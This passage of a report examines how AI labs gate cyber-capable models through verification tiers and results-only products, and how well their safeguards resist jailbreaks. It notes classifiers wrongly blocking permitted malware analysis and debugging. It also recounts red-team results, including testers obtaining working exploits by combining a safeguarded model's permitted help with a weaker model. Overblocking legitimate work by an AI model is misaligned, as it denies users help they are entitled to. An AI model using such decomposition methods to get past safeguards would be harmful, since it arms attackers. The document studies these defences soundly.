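Individuals must be at least 18 and prove their identity. Since 1 September they have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that a thief would have to steal along with the password.

Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI also forbids them to resell the access or build it into products for outsiders. Anthropic limits access to the uses the applicant described and reserves the right to narrow or revoke it, according to a September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026).

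An applicant can lie about those uses, just as anyone can lie in a chat, but the provider knows who made the statement and can hold that person or company to it. Under its contract, OpenAI can make a customer pay for third-party claims that arise from misuse of the approved credentials, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Lying is therefore riskier for an applicant than for someone in an anonymous conversation.

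Verified users also accept closer monitoring. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as trading more surveillance for fewer filters. Members must let Anthropic retain their data.

Users can lose their access abruptly. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user describes passing verification, using the model for a day and then finding the account marked as ineligible. Others replied that the same had happened to them. These posts are too few to establish how common the problem is. The cause may have been a technical fault, but for someone investigating a break-in, that would be as bad as a deliberate withdrawal.

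### Anthropic's three tiers

Project Glasswing was the narrowest of these schemes, with roughly 200 members after the June expansion (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). New members had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. Anthropic planned to admit more infrastructure providers, safety testers and maintainers of critical open-source software next.

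三村 (2026) reports in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* that the project had found more than 129,000 validated vulnerabilities by October. The June figure of 10,000 counted only flaws of high or critical severity, so comparing the two would exaggerate the growth.

The Cyber Verification Program was open to far more applicants but offered less. Its single level of access reduced the safeguards on certain Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic replaced it with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), the new programme absorbed Glasswing, and only some vetted US organisations had been able to use Mythos 5.1 before.

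Defense Access covers security monitoring, incident response and malware analysis, and individual researchers can apply for it. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which is for penetration testing and simulated attacks. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and the strictest requirements. No approval lifts the blocks on prohibited work such as ransomware or stealing data on a large scale.

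The shop's programmer shouldn't need any of this, because the public models are already allowed to look for flaws in source code. But Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, even though it classes reverse engineering malware as harmless. Verification therefore partly makes up for the classifiers' mistakes, because some applicants are asking for help that Anthropic never meant to withhold.

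The counterpart for biology is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which has its own eligibility criteria under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. A vaccine researcher whose questions Fable blocks can apply to the program for access to Mythos. Checking affiliations should work better in biology than in software, because people who handle dangerous viruses nearly always work for a laboratory that can vouch for them, while volunteers maintain much important code at home.

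### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company divided its access into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gave approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red added models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber on an internal set of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the outside filters made almost no difference because GPT-5.6 Sol is itself trained to refuse such requests, so OpenAI had to train another model to offer that help. The test is a poor measure of Blue's value for ordinary defensive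 work because it consists of the kind of request that Blue is supposed to leave blocked.

Red access largely gives users permission to do more, since the specialised model complies with more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol but is not always more capable. It did better on one test of turning known flaws into exploits and worse on another, ExploitBench, under the standard limits. It also scored lower at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports.

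The permission can still be valuable to defenders. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a flaw in V8, a component of Chrome, that could make the software skip a bounds check. The shop's product page has the same omission, but V8 runs on a vast number of computers. Google has fixed the flaw.

### Astra and the Critical rating

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. On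 1 September, Astra became the first of its models that OpenAI rated Critical.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 more recent V8 flaws. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

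OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the refusals, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers and monitoring. It applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, so a user's identity and history can affect their access even without an application.

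OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced security abilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue.

By late November it had only partly done so. Blue users get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation also has Red approval, and reduced refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra require Red approval. OpenAI does not accept Red applications from individuals, though a few have it as an exception. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check open to individuals and still get the same Astra as the public. Anthropic offers individuals more, since its lowest tier gives them a version of Mythos.

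| Programme | Who can get in | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, until October | About 200 chosen organisations | Mythos models without the cyber classifiers | Malicious requests that the model refuses |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response | Penetration testing, prohibited uses |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, simulated attacks | Prohibited uses |
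| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses, governments | Malware analysis, checking patches, on models such as GPT-6 Sol | Advanced attack work, reduced refusals on Astra in most cases |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and Astra with reduced refusals | Some high-risk requests, and GPT-6 Cyber without separate approval |

Neither company said in its August announcement how many users it had admitted to its verification programme. Without the numbers of applications and rejections, outsiders can't tell how many legitimate defenders the checks exclude.

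### Matching credentials to content

Both companies decide access mainly by tier and model. Wybitul proposed a more flexible system in 2025 that would decide access for each answer. Classifiers would sort answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and the system would check whether the user had the credentials for that category.

If an answer clearly belonged to a restricted category, an unverified user would be refused and told which credentials would unlock it. In borderline cases the model would finish its answer, and the system would log the exchange for review. Verified users would get their answers as usual, although the system would keep a record. Wybitul suggests starting with just two categories. Most subjects would need no verification, and high-risk ones would need an organisational email address and confirmation from an authorised representative of the organisation.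 Outside companies that already verify identities would check users, and the requirements would be public so that people could get their credentials in advance.

The system would make it harder to get help with a harmful project by splitting it into innocent-sounding questions, because each answer would require credentials based on its content, however harmless the stated purpose.

Wybitul leaves open how finely to divide the categories and how much proof each should require. Wybitul also acknowledges that the proposal would bring some loss of privacy, unequal access and more friction from false positives. Developers might have to coordinate, since customers could otherwise leave for a provider with fewer checks.

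For code, a strict system would stop the video library's maintainers as soon as the model found their memory error, before they got the useful part of the answer. A lenient system would review the answer only after giving it, when an attacker would already have it too. A confirmed affiliation is good evidence of who people are, but weak evidence that they are allowed to test a particular program.

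### Results without the model

A provider can avoid some of these decisions by running the strong model itself and giving customers only the results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert cannot then ask the model for an exploit.

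In August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. An earlier version on Opus 4.8 had helped customers patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, CyberScoop reports. An administrator at a company on the Enterprise plan turns the product on, and a user selects the code to scan. Mythos 5 returns a list of findings, each with the type of weakness, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. The user then works on the fix in Claude Code with the company's usual models, and a person must approve every patch.

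Anthropic is also letting security companies build Mythos 5 into their own products, where it does a fixed task in the background. OpenAI runs a similar programme, whose 16 named members include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) stresses that access to the model stays with the partner. Some of the work is consultancy, in which consultants may use the model to run a penetration test for a customer who never uses it.

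How much these products withhold depends on what they deliver. An alert that someone is attacking a company's server reveals little that would help someone attack another target. A finding from Claude Security reveals a great deal, since it states what kind of flaw the code has and how to remove it. Such findings are the result of vulnerability discovery, the ability Anthropic was trying to withhold in June. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *Fable 5.1 sucht Lücken, Astra wird eingehegt* that for many website flaws, such a description practically contains the exploit. A customer could also give a finding about a memory error to another model and ask it for an exploit.

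The design does prevent the customer from directing the strong model through the rest of an attack. It also makes large-scale misuse easier to notice, because every scan is tied to a paying company. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for code the customer owns, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks ownership. Open-source code would be hard to check, since anybody can put a copy in a company's repository.

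Honest users also can't discuss the results with the model. The shop's programmer might want to ask Mythos why a negative number causes trouble, or whether a different fix would be safer, but would have to ask a weaker model that didn't find the flaw. This matters for difficult bugs, where a patch can look right but leave the defect in place. Still, for a company that couldn't get Mythos any other way, a finding with a suggested fix is far better than a refusal.

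### Small teams and volunteers

Jaya Baloo, the chief operating and security officer of the security company Aisle, fairly summarizes the case for restricting access in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. A capable model makes years of expertise available through a simple interface. Restrictions won't stop the best government hackers, but they can slow the spread of those skills to everyone else.

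Baloo nevertheless thinks the restrictions hurt defenders more. Attackers don't have to wait for budget or purchasing approval. Large companies can hire people to make up for a missing tool, but small firms and public bodies can't, although they would gain most from a model that does a specialist's work. Baloo and Luta Security's Katie Moussouris both compare the situation to the 1990s, when US export rules on encryption left ordinary users with weaker protection. The comparison supports their point that restrictions can hurt defenders, but encryption mostly protects people, whereas a model that writes exploits can directly harm them.

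The companies have responded with money and wider eligibility. Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Individuals also now have access to Anthropic's lowest tier. These changes make the objection weaker than it was in June, when Mythos was available only to selected organisations.

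But money doesn't remove every obstacle. Anthropic is starting its fund with a few large grants, which are unlikely to reach a volunteer who maintains one small library, and its *Cyber Verification Program* is closed to people on the free plan. Finding more flaws also helps a project only if someone has time to check and fix them, and credits don't provide that time. Baloo mentions that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had announced a month's break from reviewing vulnerability reports because there were so many.

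Delay is easier to reduce. A hospital can apply for access before an emergency, and a provider can publish its criteria and a deadline for decisions. Hugging Face could hardly have waited for approval while investigating its break-in in July.

### Stolen accounts and private gatekeepers

Verification gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts. Anthropic has given members of Defense Access until 15 December to adopt a login method that resists phishing and to stop using API keys, which let a program use the model without a person logging in. A key is a string of characters, and people regularly leave keys in files where others find them. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted model, only from network addresses the customer has registered.

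These measures should stop many thieves, but they don't stop an employee who misuses genuine access. Monitoring may eventually catch such a person, but legitimate penetration testing looks so much like an attack that the provider may need to ask the employer whether a job was authorised.

The companies also have a lot of power over who counts as a defender. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is becoming a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data. A security firm that gets Mythos or Astra can offer customers something its rivals can't. The companies that decide who gets access also sell security products, and Fortune reports that OpenAI considers defensive sales a critical source of revenue.

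OpenAI's stated criteria leave plenty of room for judgement. They include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours large and well-connected organisations. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract alone can't guarantee access, which helps prevent the most obvious abuse. Outside verification of the kind Wybitul proposes would help more, particularly if rejected applicants could appeal, but it would be slower, and a government that did the checking might favour its own contractors.

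Even organizations with access are at risk because they depend on a few providers. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in its security work with OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. In June, the members of Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 overnight. Baloo advises security chiefs to treat models like any other supply that might fail.

### Restricting cryptographic findings

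In December, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to knowledge that their models had already produced. They disclosed in a joint statement on the 5th that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They promptly told the US government about them.

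The companies have limited who can see the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The public got something like the output of a results-only product. The companies' recommended remedy is to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

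Researchers can learn much less from the remedy than from a software patch, because replacing one cryptographic method with another doesn't show what was wrong with the old one. They do learn from the announcement that there is something to find and which methods are unaffected. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third probably could too.

Secrecy can therefore only give people time to replace the old methods, which will take longer than fixing a flaw in one program because everyone who uses them has to switch. The new safeguards may also hinder honest cryptographers. As the companies themselves point out, people trust a cryptographic system after it has survived repeated attempts to break it, so a model that refuses to attack cryptography can't help test it.

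## Whether the withheld help can be obtained anyway

People may still be able to get help that a provider withholds, either by getting past the safeguards or by using another model that offers the same help. Outside testers have attacked the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable models since before the June launch, and they got little that was dangerous from those models alone. In September, however, one team produced four working exploits by using Fable 5.1 together with a weaker model.

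### Tests of Fable 5 in June

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty, which pays people for the jailbreaks they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Nearly all of those hours came from a public competition to get past very similar safeguards on an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated the hours from the competition's roughly 100,000 attempts, which produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, fairly simple task.

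A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. If each took as long as an attempt in the public competition, all 2,000 took only about 20 hours in total.

Opus 4.8 is a reasonable stand-in because it had the same classifier and Anthropic chose tasks that models of roughly its strength can usually complete. When testers failed, the safeguards were probably the reason, rather than the model's lack of skill. But the probe that does the first check reads the internal calculations of the model it guards, so Opus 4.8 needed its own version. Anthropic acknowledges this difference and that testers could not automate their attacks.

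Testing for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak falls well short of showing that none exists. If testers found them at a constant average rate of one every 333 hours, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. This calculation also assumes that all hours of testing are equally productive, which they aren't.

Britain's AI Security Institute got the model to answer single questions about attacks within a few hours, including questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In about two more days, it sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but it could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute called these results interim and warned that the time it took does not measure how robust the safeguards are. Anthropic was therefore right that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but it launched the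 model while a skilled team was, in its own words, making progress towards one.

The US government's testers judged the safeguards more favourably, calling them extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic does not report how many hours they spent, which tasks they tried or how often they succeeded, so their judgement is hard to compare with the institute's results.

Anthropic also used an automated attacker, which had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short offensive task. The attacker succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, each with its usual safeguards. This is probably the clearest evidence that the new safeguards made a difference, since the attacker and the tasks stayed the same.

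The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of the exploit-writing test ExploitBench when nobody was trying to evade them. The classifier took an average of 27 turns to flag a run, which allowed a fair amount of work to be done first, though the early turns of such a task may look much like ordinary debugging.

### Tests of later models

Anthropic reran the automated attacker on Fable 5.1 with a revised set of tasks and found the model about as robust as Fable 5. It also hired some of the same outside firms, including Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs. Gray Swan independently wrote its own tasks and ran its own automated attacker on them.

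| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | What the tester obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, June | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two single-task jailbreaks |
| Private bounty, June | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| AI Security Institute, June | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers and some multi-step work |
| Trajectory Labs, June | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak, five on another approach | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
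| 10a Labs, June | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable in an attack |
| Gray Swan, September | Fable 5.1 | 24 code files, 200 questions | Known flaws, some inputs that trigger them, two useful answers |

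Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws in the code files and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrate them, but never to write a working exploit. Anthropic doesn't count the flaws or the inputs as failures, because its policy now permits both. In June, it had treated much the same result as a bypass and trained a new classifier to stop it. Part of the good result in September comes from a narrower definition of what the safeguards should prevent. That definition seems right for a model that repairs code, but it makes the two sets of tests harder to compare.

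Anthropic also changed how it summarises its results. In June it emphasised that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and in September that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that offers high uplift. The September statement therefore rules out less, because a universal jailbreak that took specialists months to find might not count as critical. Trajectory Labs, however, separately reported finding no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

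Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If both are true, the older classifiers were blocking many requests without improving safety. Later that month, however, Anthropic judged that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for even more capable models.

The 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reports for Astra measures something different, namely how often the model refuses harmful requests before any outside classifier steps in. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

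```
1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%
```

A request that fails once will often fail again, so real attempts are not independent. But even a high refusal rate gives weak protection against people who can keep trying unnoticed. The same person is much less of a threat if the provider sees nine failures and closes the account.

### Four exploits from two models

Each of Trajectory Labs' tasks for Fable 5.1 required reproducing an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. The testers reported 11 possible breaks across four of the tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one break involved only finding and patching the flaw, which it permits. In the other ten, Fable 5.1 had again supplied only help that the policy allows on its own, such as repairs, tests and explanations. Six of the ten produced no working exploit. The other four did, including one for the well-known Log4Shell flaw, but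 only with the help of a second, less capable model.

Anthropic finds this fairly reassuring because the safeguards blocked requests that stated the real aim, the testers had to do a lot of manual work, and in every successful case the second model supplied the critical steps that turned the material into an attack. Anthropic also expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. This is plausible for well-known vulnerabilities, and if true, it means Fable 5.1's help made no real difference. But Anthropic reports no test of the weaker model alone on the same tasks, so readers can't tell whether the testers needed Fable 5.1.

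Suppose an evaluator runs 100 hypothetical attempts with each of three set-ups. The weaker model alone succeeds in 10, and the strong model without safeguards succeeds in 80, so access to the strong model could give an attacker 70 more successes. If the weaker model and the safeguarded strong model together succeed in 15 attempts, the safeguards have prevented 65 of those 70. If the pair succeeds in 60, the safeguards have prevented only 20. A test of the safeguarded model alone might record no successes in either case.

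Providers mostly test safeguards one model at a time, because that is the product they control, but attackers can use as many models as they like. A fair test of a safeguard would give the attacker both the safeguarded model and the best freely available one, then compare the results with what the attacker can do using the freely available model alone. The result would go out of date whenever a better freely available model appeared, even if the provider had changed nothing.

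The provider can't easily fix the problem by blocking the material that Fable 5.1 supplied, because the shop's programmer also needs a repair with a test and an explanation after a crash. The safeguards had no way to detect how the testers would use that material elsewhere. Anthropic's 30 days of logs are also less useful here, since they contain only its own model's part of the work. If the second model runs on the attacker's own computer, nobody else has a record of the rest.

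### Rival and open-weight models

Several weaker models had matched what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, but that code contained known or planted flaws. Scores on harder tests give a better idea of how far the alternatives were behind. Anthropic published these in June, all measured with safeguards off:

| Model | Found a flaw, unaided (OSS-Fuzz) | Reproduced a flaw from a description (CyberGym) | Average exploit steps reached, out of 16 (ExploitBench) |
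|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 83.8% | 10.75 |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 83.1% | 9.90 |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 78.1% | 5.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | Not reported | 4.44 |

Opus 4.8, which anyone could use, was 18.5 points behind Mythos 5 at finding flaws without help, but the gap was under six points when the models received a description of the flaw. So an attacker who already has a rough idea of what is wrong with a program loses little by using the weaker model. The gap was much wider for writing exploits. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

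On the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks, Mythos 5 did about as well as Mythos Preview and better than GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model the institute had tested. This counts against the sceptics who thought GPT-5.5 had already caught up. In another of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 completed a full attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real company with a security team would be a harder target.

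About a month and a half after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic released Opus 5 to the public, which nearly closed the gap on OSS-Fuzz. By September, OpenAI's Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, though OpenAI restricted the model's advanced security abilities.

In November Mythos was ahead again, though on a different test. Mythos 5.2 scored about eight points higher than the generally available Opus 5.5 at rediscovering public vulnerabilities, and the rival frontier models in Pogorelec's report had missed one in six of Mythos's confirmed bugs. So in late 2026 people without access to Mythos could find most, but not all, of the same flaws. The flaws they missed are probably the subtlest, and could be very useful to an attacker because defenders with ordinary tools would have missed them too.

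None of these scores is for an open-weight model. Open-weight models matter more to this question than closed rivals do, because OpenAI can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts, but nobody can do that to a model running on someone else's hardware. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reported in June that China's Zhipu AI was filling the gap left by Fable 5 with GLM-5.2. Hugging Face later used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, but reading an attack log is a different skill from finding a new flaw, so that success doesn't show how close the model was to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities.

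In early June, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release Mythos-class models with fewer protections within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. If the forecast is right, the first such release will come between December 2026 and June 2027, and much of what Anthropic still withholds from the public in December will be available elsewhere within about half a year.

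### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, published in July, takes other available tools into account. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do it | Expert-level output with severe consequences |
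| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the technique into an attack | Much skilled prompting and many retries | Works in one or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Already public |

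The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The levels are informational, low, medium, high and critical, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Assessors may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example when the developer cannot quickly block the technique or when it is more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak.

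Capability gain depends partly on how reliable the output is. If a jailbroken model lists fifty suspected flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick them out, which lowers the score. The skill needed to prompt the model counts under ease of weaponization instead, so a technique can give security experts a great deal of help and still be very awkward to use.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been serious in December 2021 is rated CJS-0 today, even though the model's output is the same, only because the available alternatives have changed.

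This is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the output is. An attacker can still do plenty of harm by exploiting an old flaw on an unpatched server, but could have done it without the jailbreak. A low rating means only that blocking the technique would prevent little harm.

The scale fits the two-model exploits less well. Fable 5.1 gave only permitted help, so arguably there was no jailbreak to rate. Assessors could rate the pair as a single technique, based on what it adds to the weaker model alone, but they would need a comparison that Anthropic didn't report. The scale also leaves a lot to judgement, and the company applying it may want a low rating, particularly if a high one could lead to another shutdown. Having Anthropic's partners help develop the scale addresses this only if someone outside the affected company checks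 the scores.

### Limits in theory

The four exploits are an example of a problem described three years earlier. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a user may be able to assemble a forbidden result from answers that are each allowed. The argument assumes that the result can be divided into harmless-looking parts, that the filter judges the parts without knowing the whole, and that the user can put them together. When all three assumptions hold, judging single answers more accurately will not prevent this. The paper concludes that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security and plan for determined adversaries, not just train a better classifier.

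In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter with less computing power than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A prompt can contain something that the model has enough computing power to work out but the filter doesn't. They prove a related limit for filters that check a model's answers. They conclude that a filter outside a model can't guarantee safety, and that good judgement has to be part of the model.

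Providers have a strong reason to use weak filters, since a classifier as large as Fable would roughly double the cost of every answer. Anthropic's safeguards don't match the theory exactly, because the probe takes Fable's internal calculations as input and so can use some of the information the model has already computed. But the probe is a very simple formula, and the result of Ball and colleagues doesn't establish how much of that information such a probe can recover.

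Both papers show that certain guarantees are impossible, but a filter without those guarantees could still stop nearly everyone. A proof that some harmful prompts will get past every weak filter doesn't establish how many there are, or how hard it is to find ones that work on a commercial model. In Anthropic's tests with the automated attacker, safeguards that came with no guarantee stopped most attempts.

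Under the argument about permitted parts, the attacker still has to know how to divide the task and assemble the answers. A person who can do that for a browser exploit needs the model less than a beginner does. A second model can do some of the assembly, as it did for Trajectory Labs, but only within its own abilities. The theory gives providers good reason not to promise complete protection. Anthropic doesn't promise it, and says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

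### Delay, cost and detection

Anthropic can't stop every jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. It expected Fable 5's safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Etay Maor, who heads threat intelligence at the security company Cato Networks, told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades". He considers the delay valuable but doubts it will stop attackers with enough time, money and motivation, who are the ones people worry about most.

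The faster a provider blocks a jailbreak, the more each exploit obtained with it costs the attacker. Suppose a group spends $10,000 on specialists to find a jailbreak that gives it one useful exploit a day. Each exploit costs $5,000 if the provider notices and blocks the technique after two days, but only $200 if that takes 50 days. Responding 25 times faster therefore raises the cost per exploit as much as making the jailbreak 25 times more expensive to find. Responding faster may well be easier, and it doesn't require blocking any more harmless requests.

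Anthropic pays outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and it said in June that it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed them. Failed attempts also help, because each one leaves a record and an attacker may need hundreds of tries.

Detection works only while the attacker uses the provider's model. If strict blocking drives attackers to an open-weight model of similar ability, it delays them only as long as the download takes, and nobody can watch what they do next. This favors blocking only what the alternatives can't do. Blocking is still useful while Mythos is ahead of the alternatives, because an attacker who leaves Fable for a weaker model loses capability.

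A few days' delay helps most when defenders are already working on the flaw. After the PHP fixes in October, attackers were breaking into decoy servers within five days. If they had needed three more days to write an exploit, many site owners would have had time to install the update. When an attacker alone knows about a flaw, a delay helps only if a defender finds the same flaw in the meantime. This is another reason to focus on blocking help with writing exploits and still allow help with finding flaws, which defenders can use to search during the extra time.

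Honest users are also much less persistent than attackers. A criminal who expects to make a million dollars from an exploit may spend a week getting past a classifier. A programmer whose debugging request triggers the same classifier will probably try once more, then accept the weaker model's answer. Blocking can therefore delay the attacker by only a week, while the programmer loses the whole benefit of the stronger model. For a browser exploit that no other public model can write, that delay may justify the programmer's loss. The loss is much harder to justify for help with debugging an ordinary crash, because the attacker could avoid the delay by asking another model.
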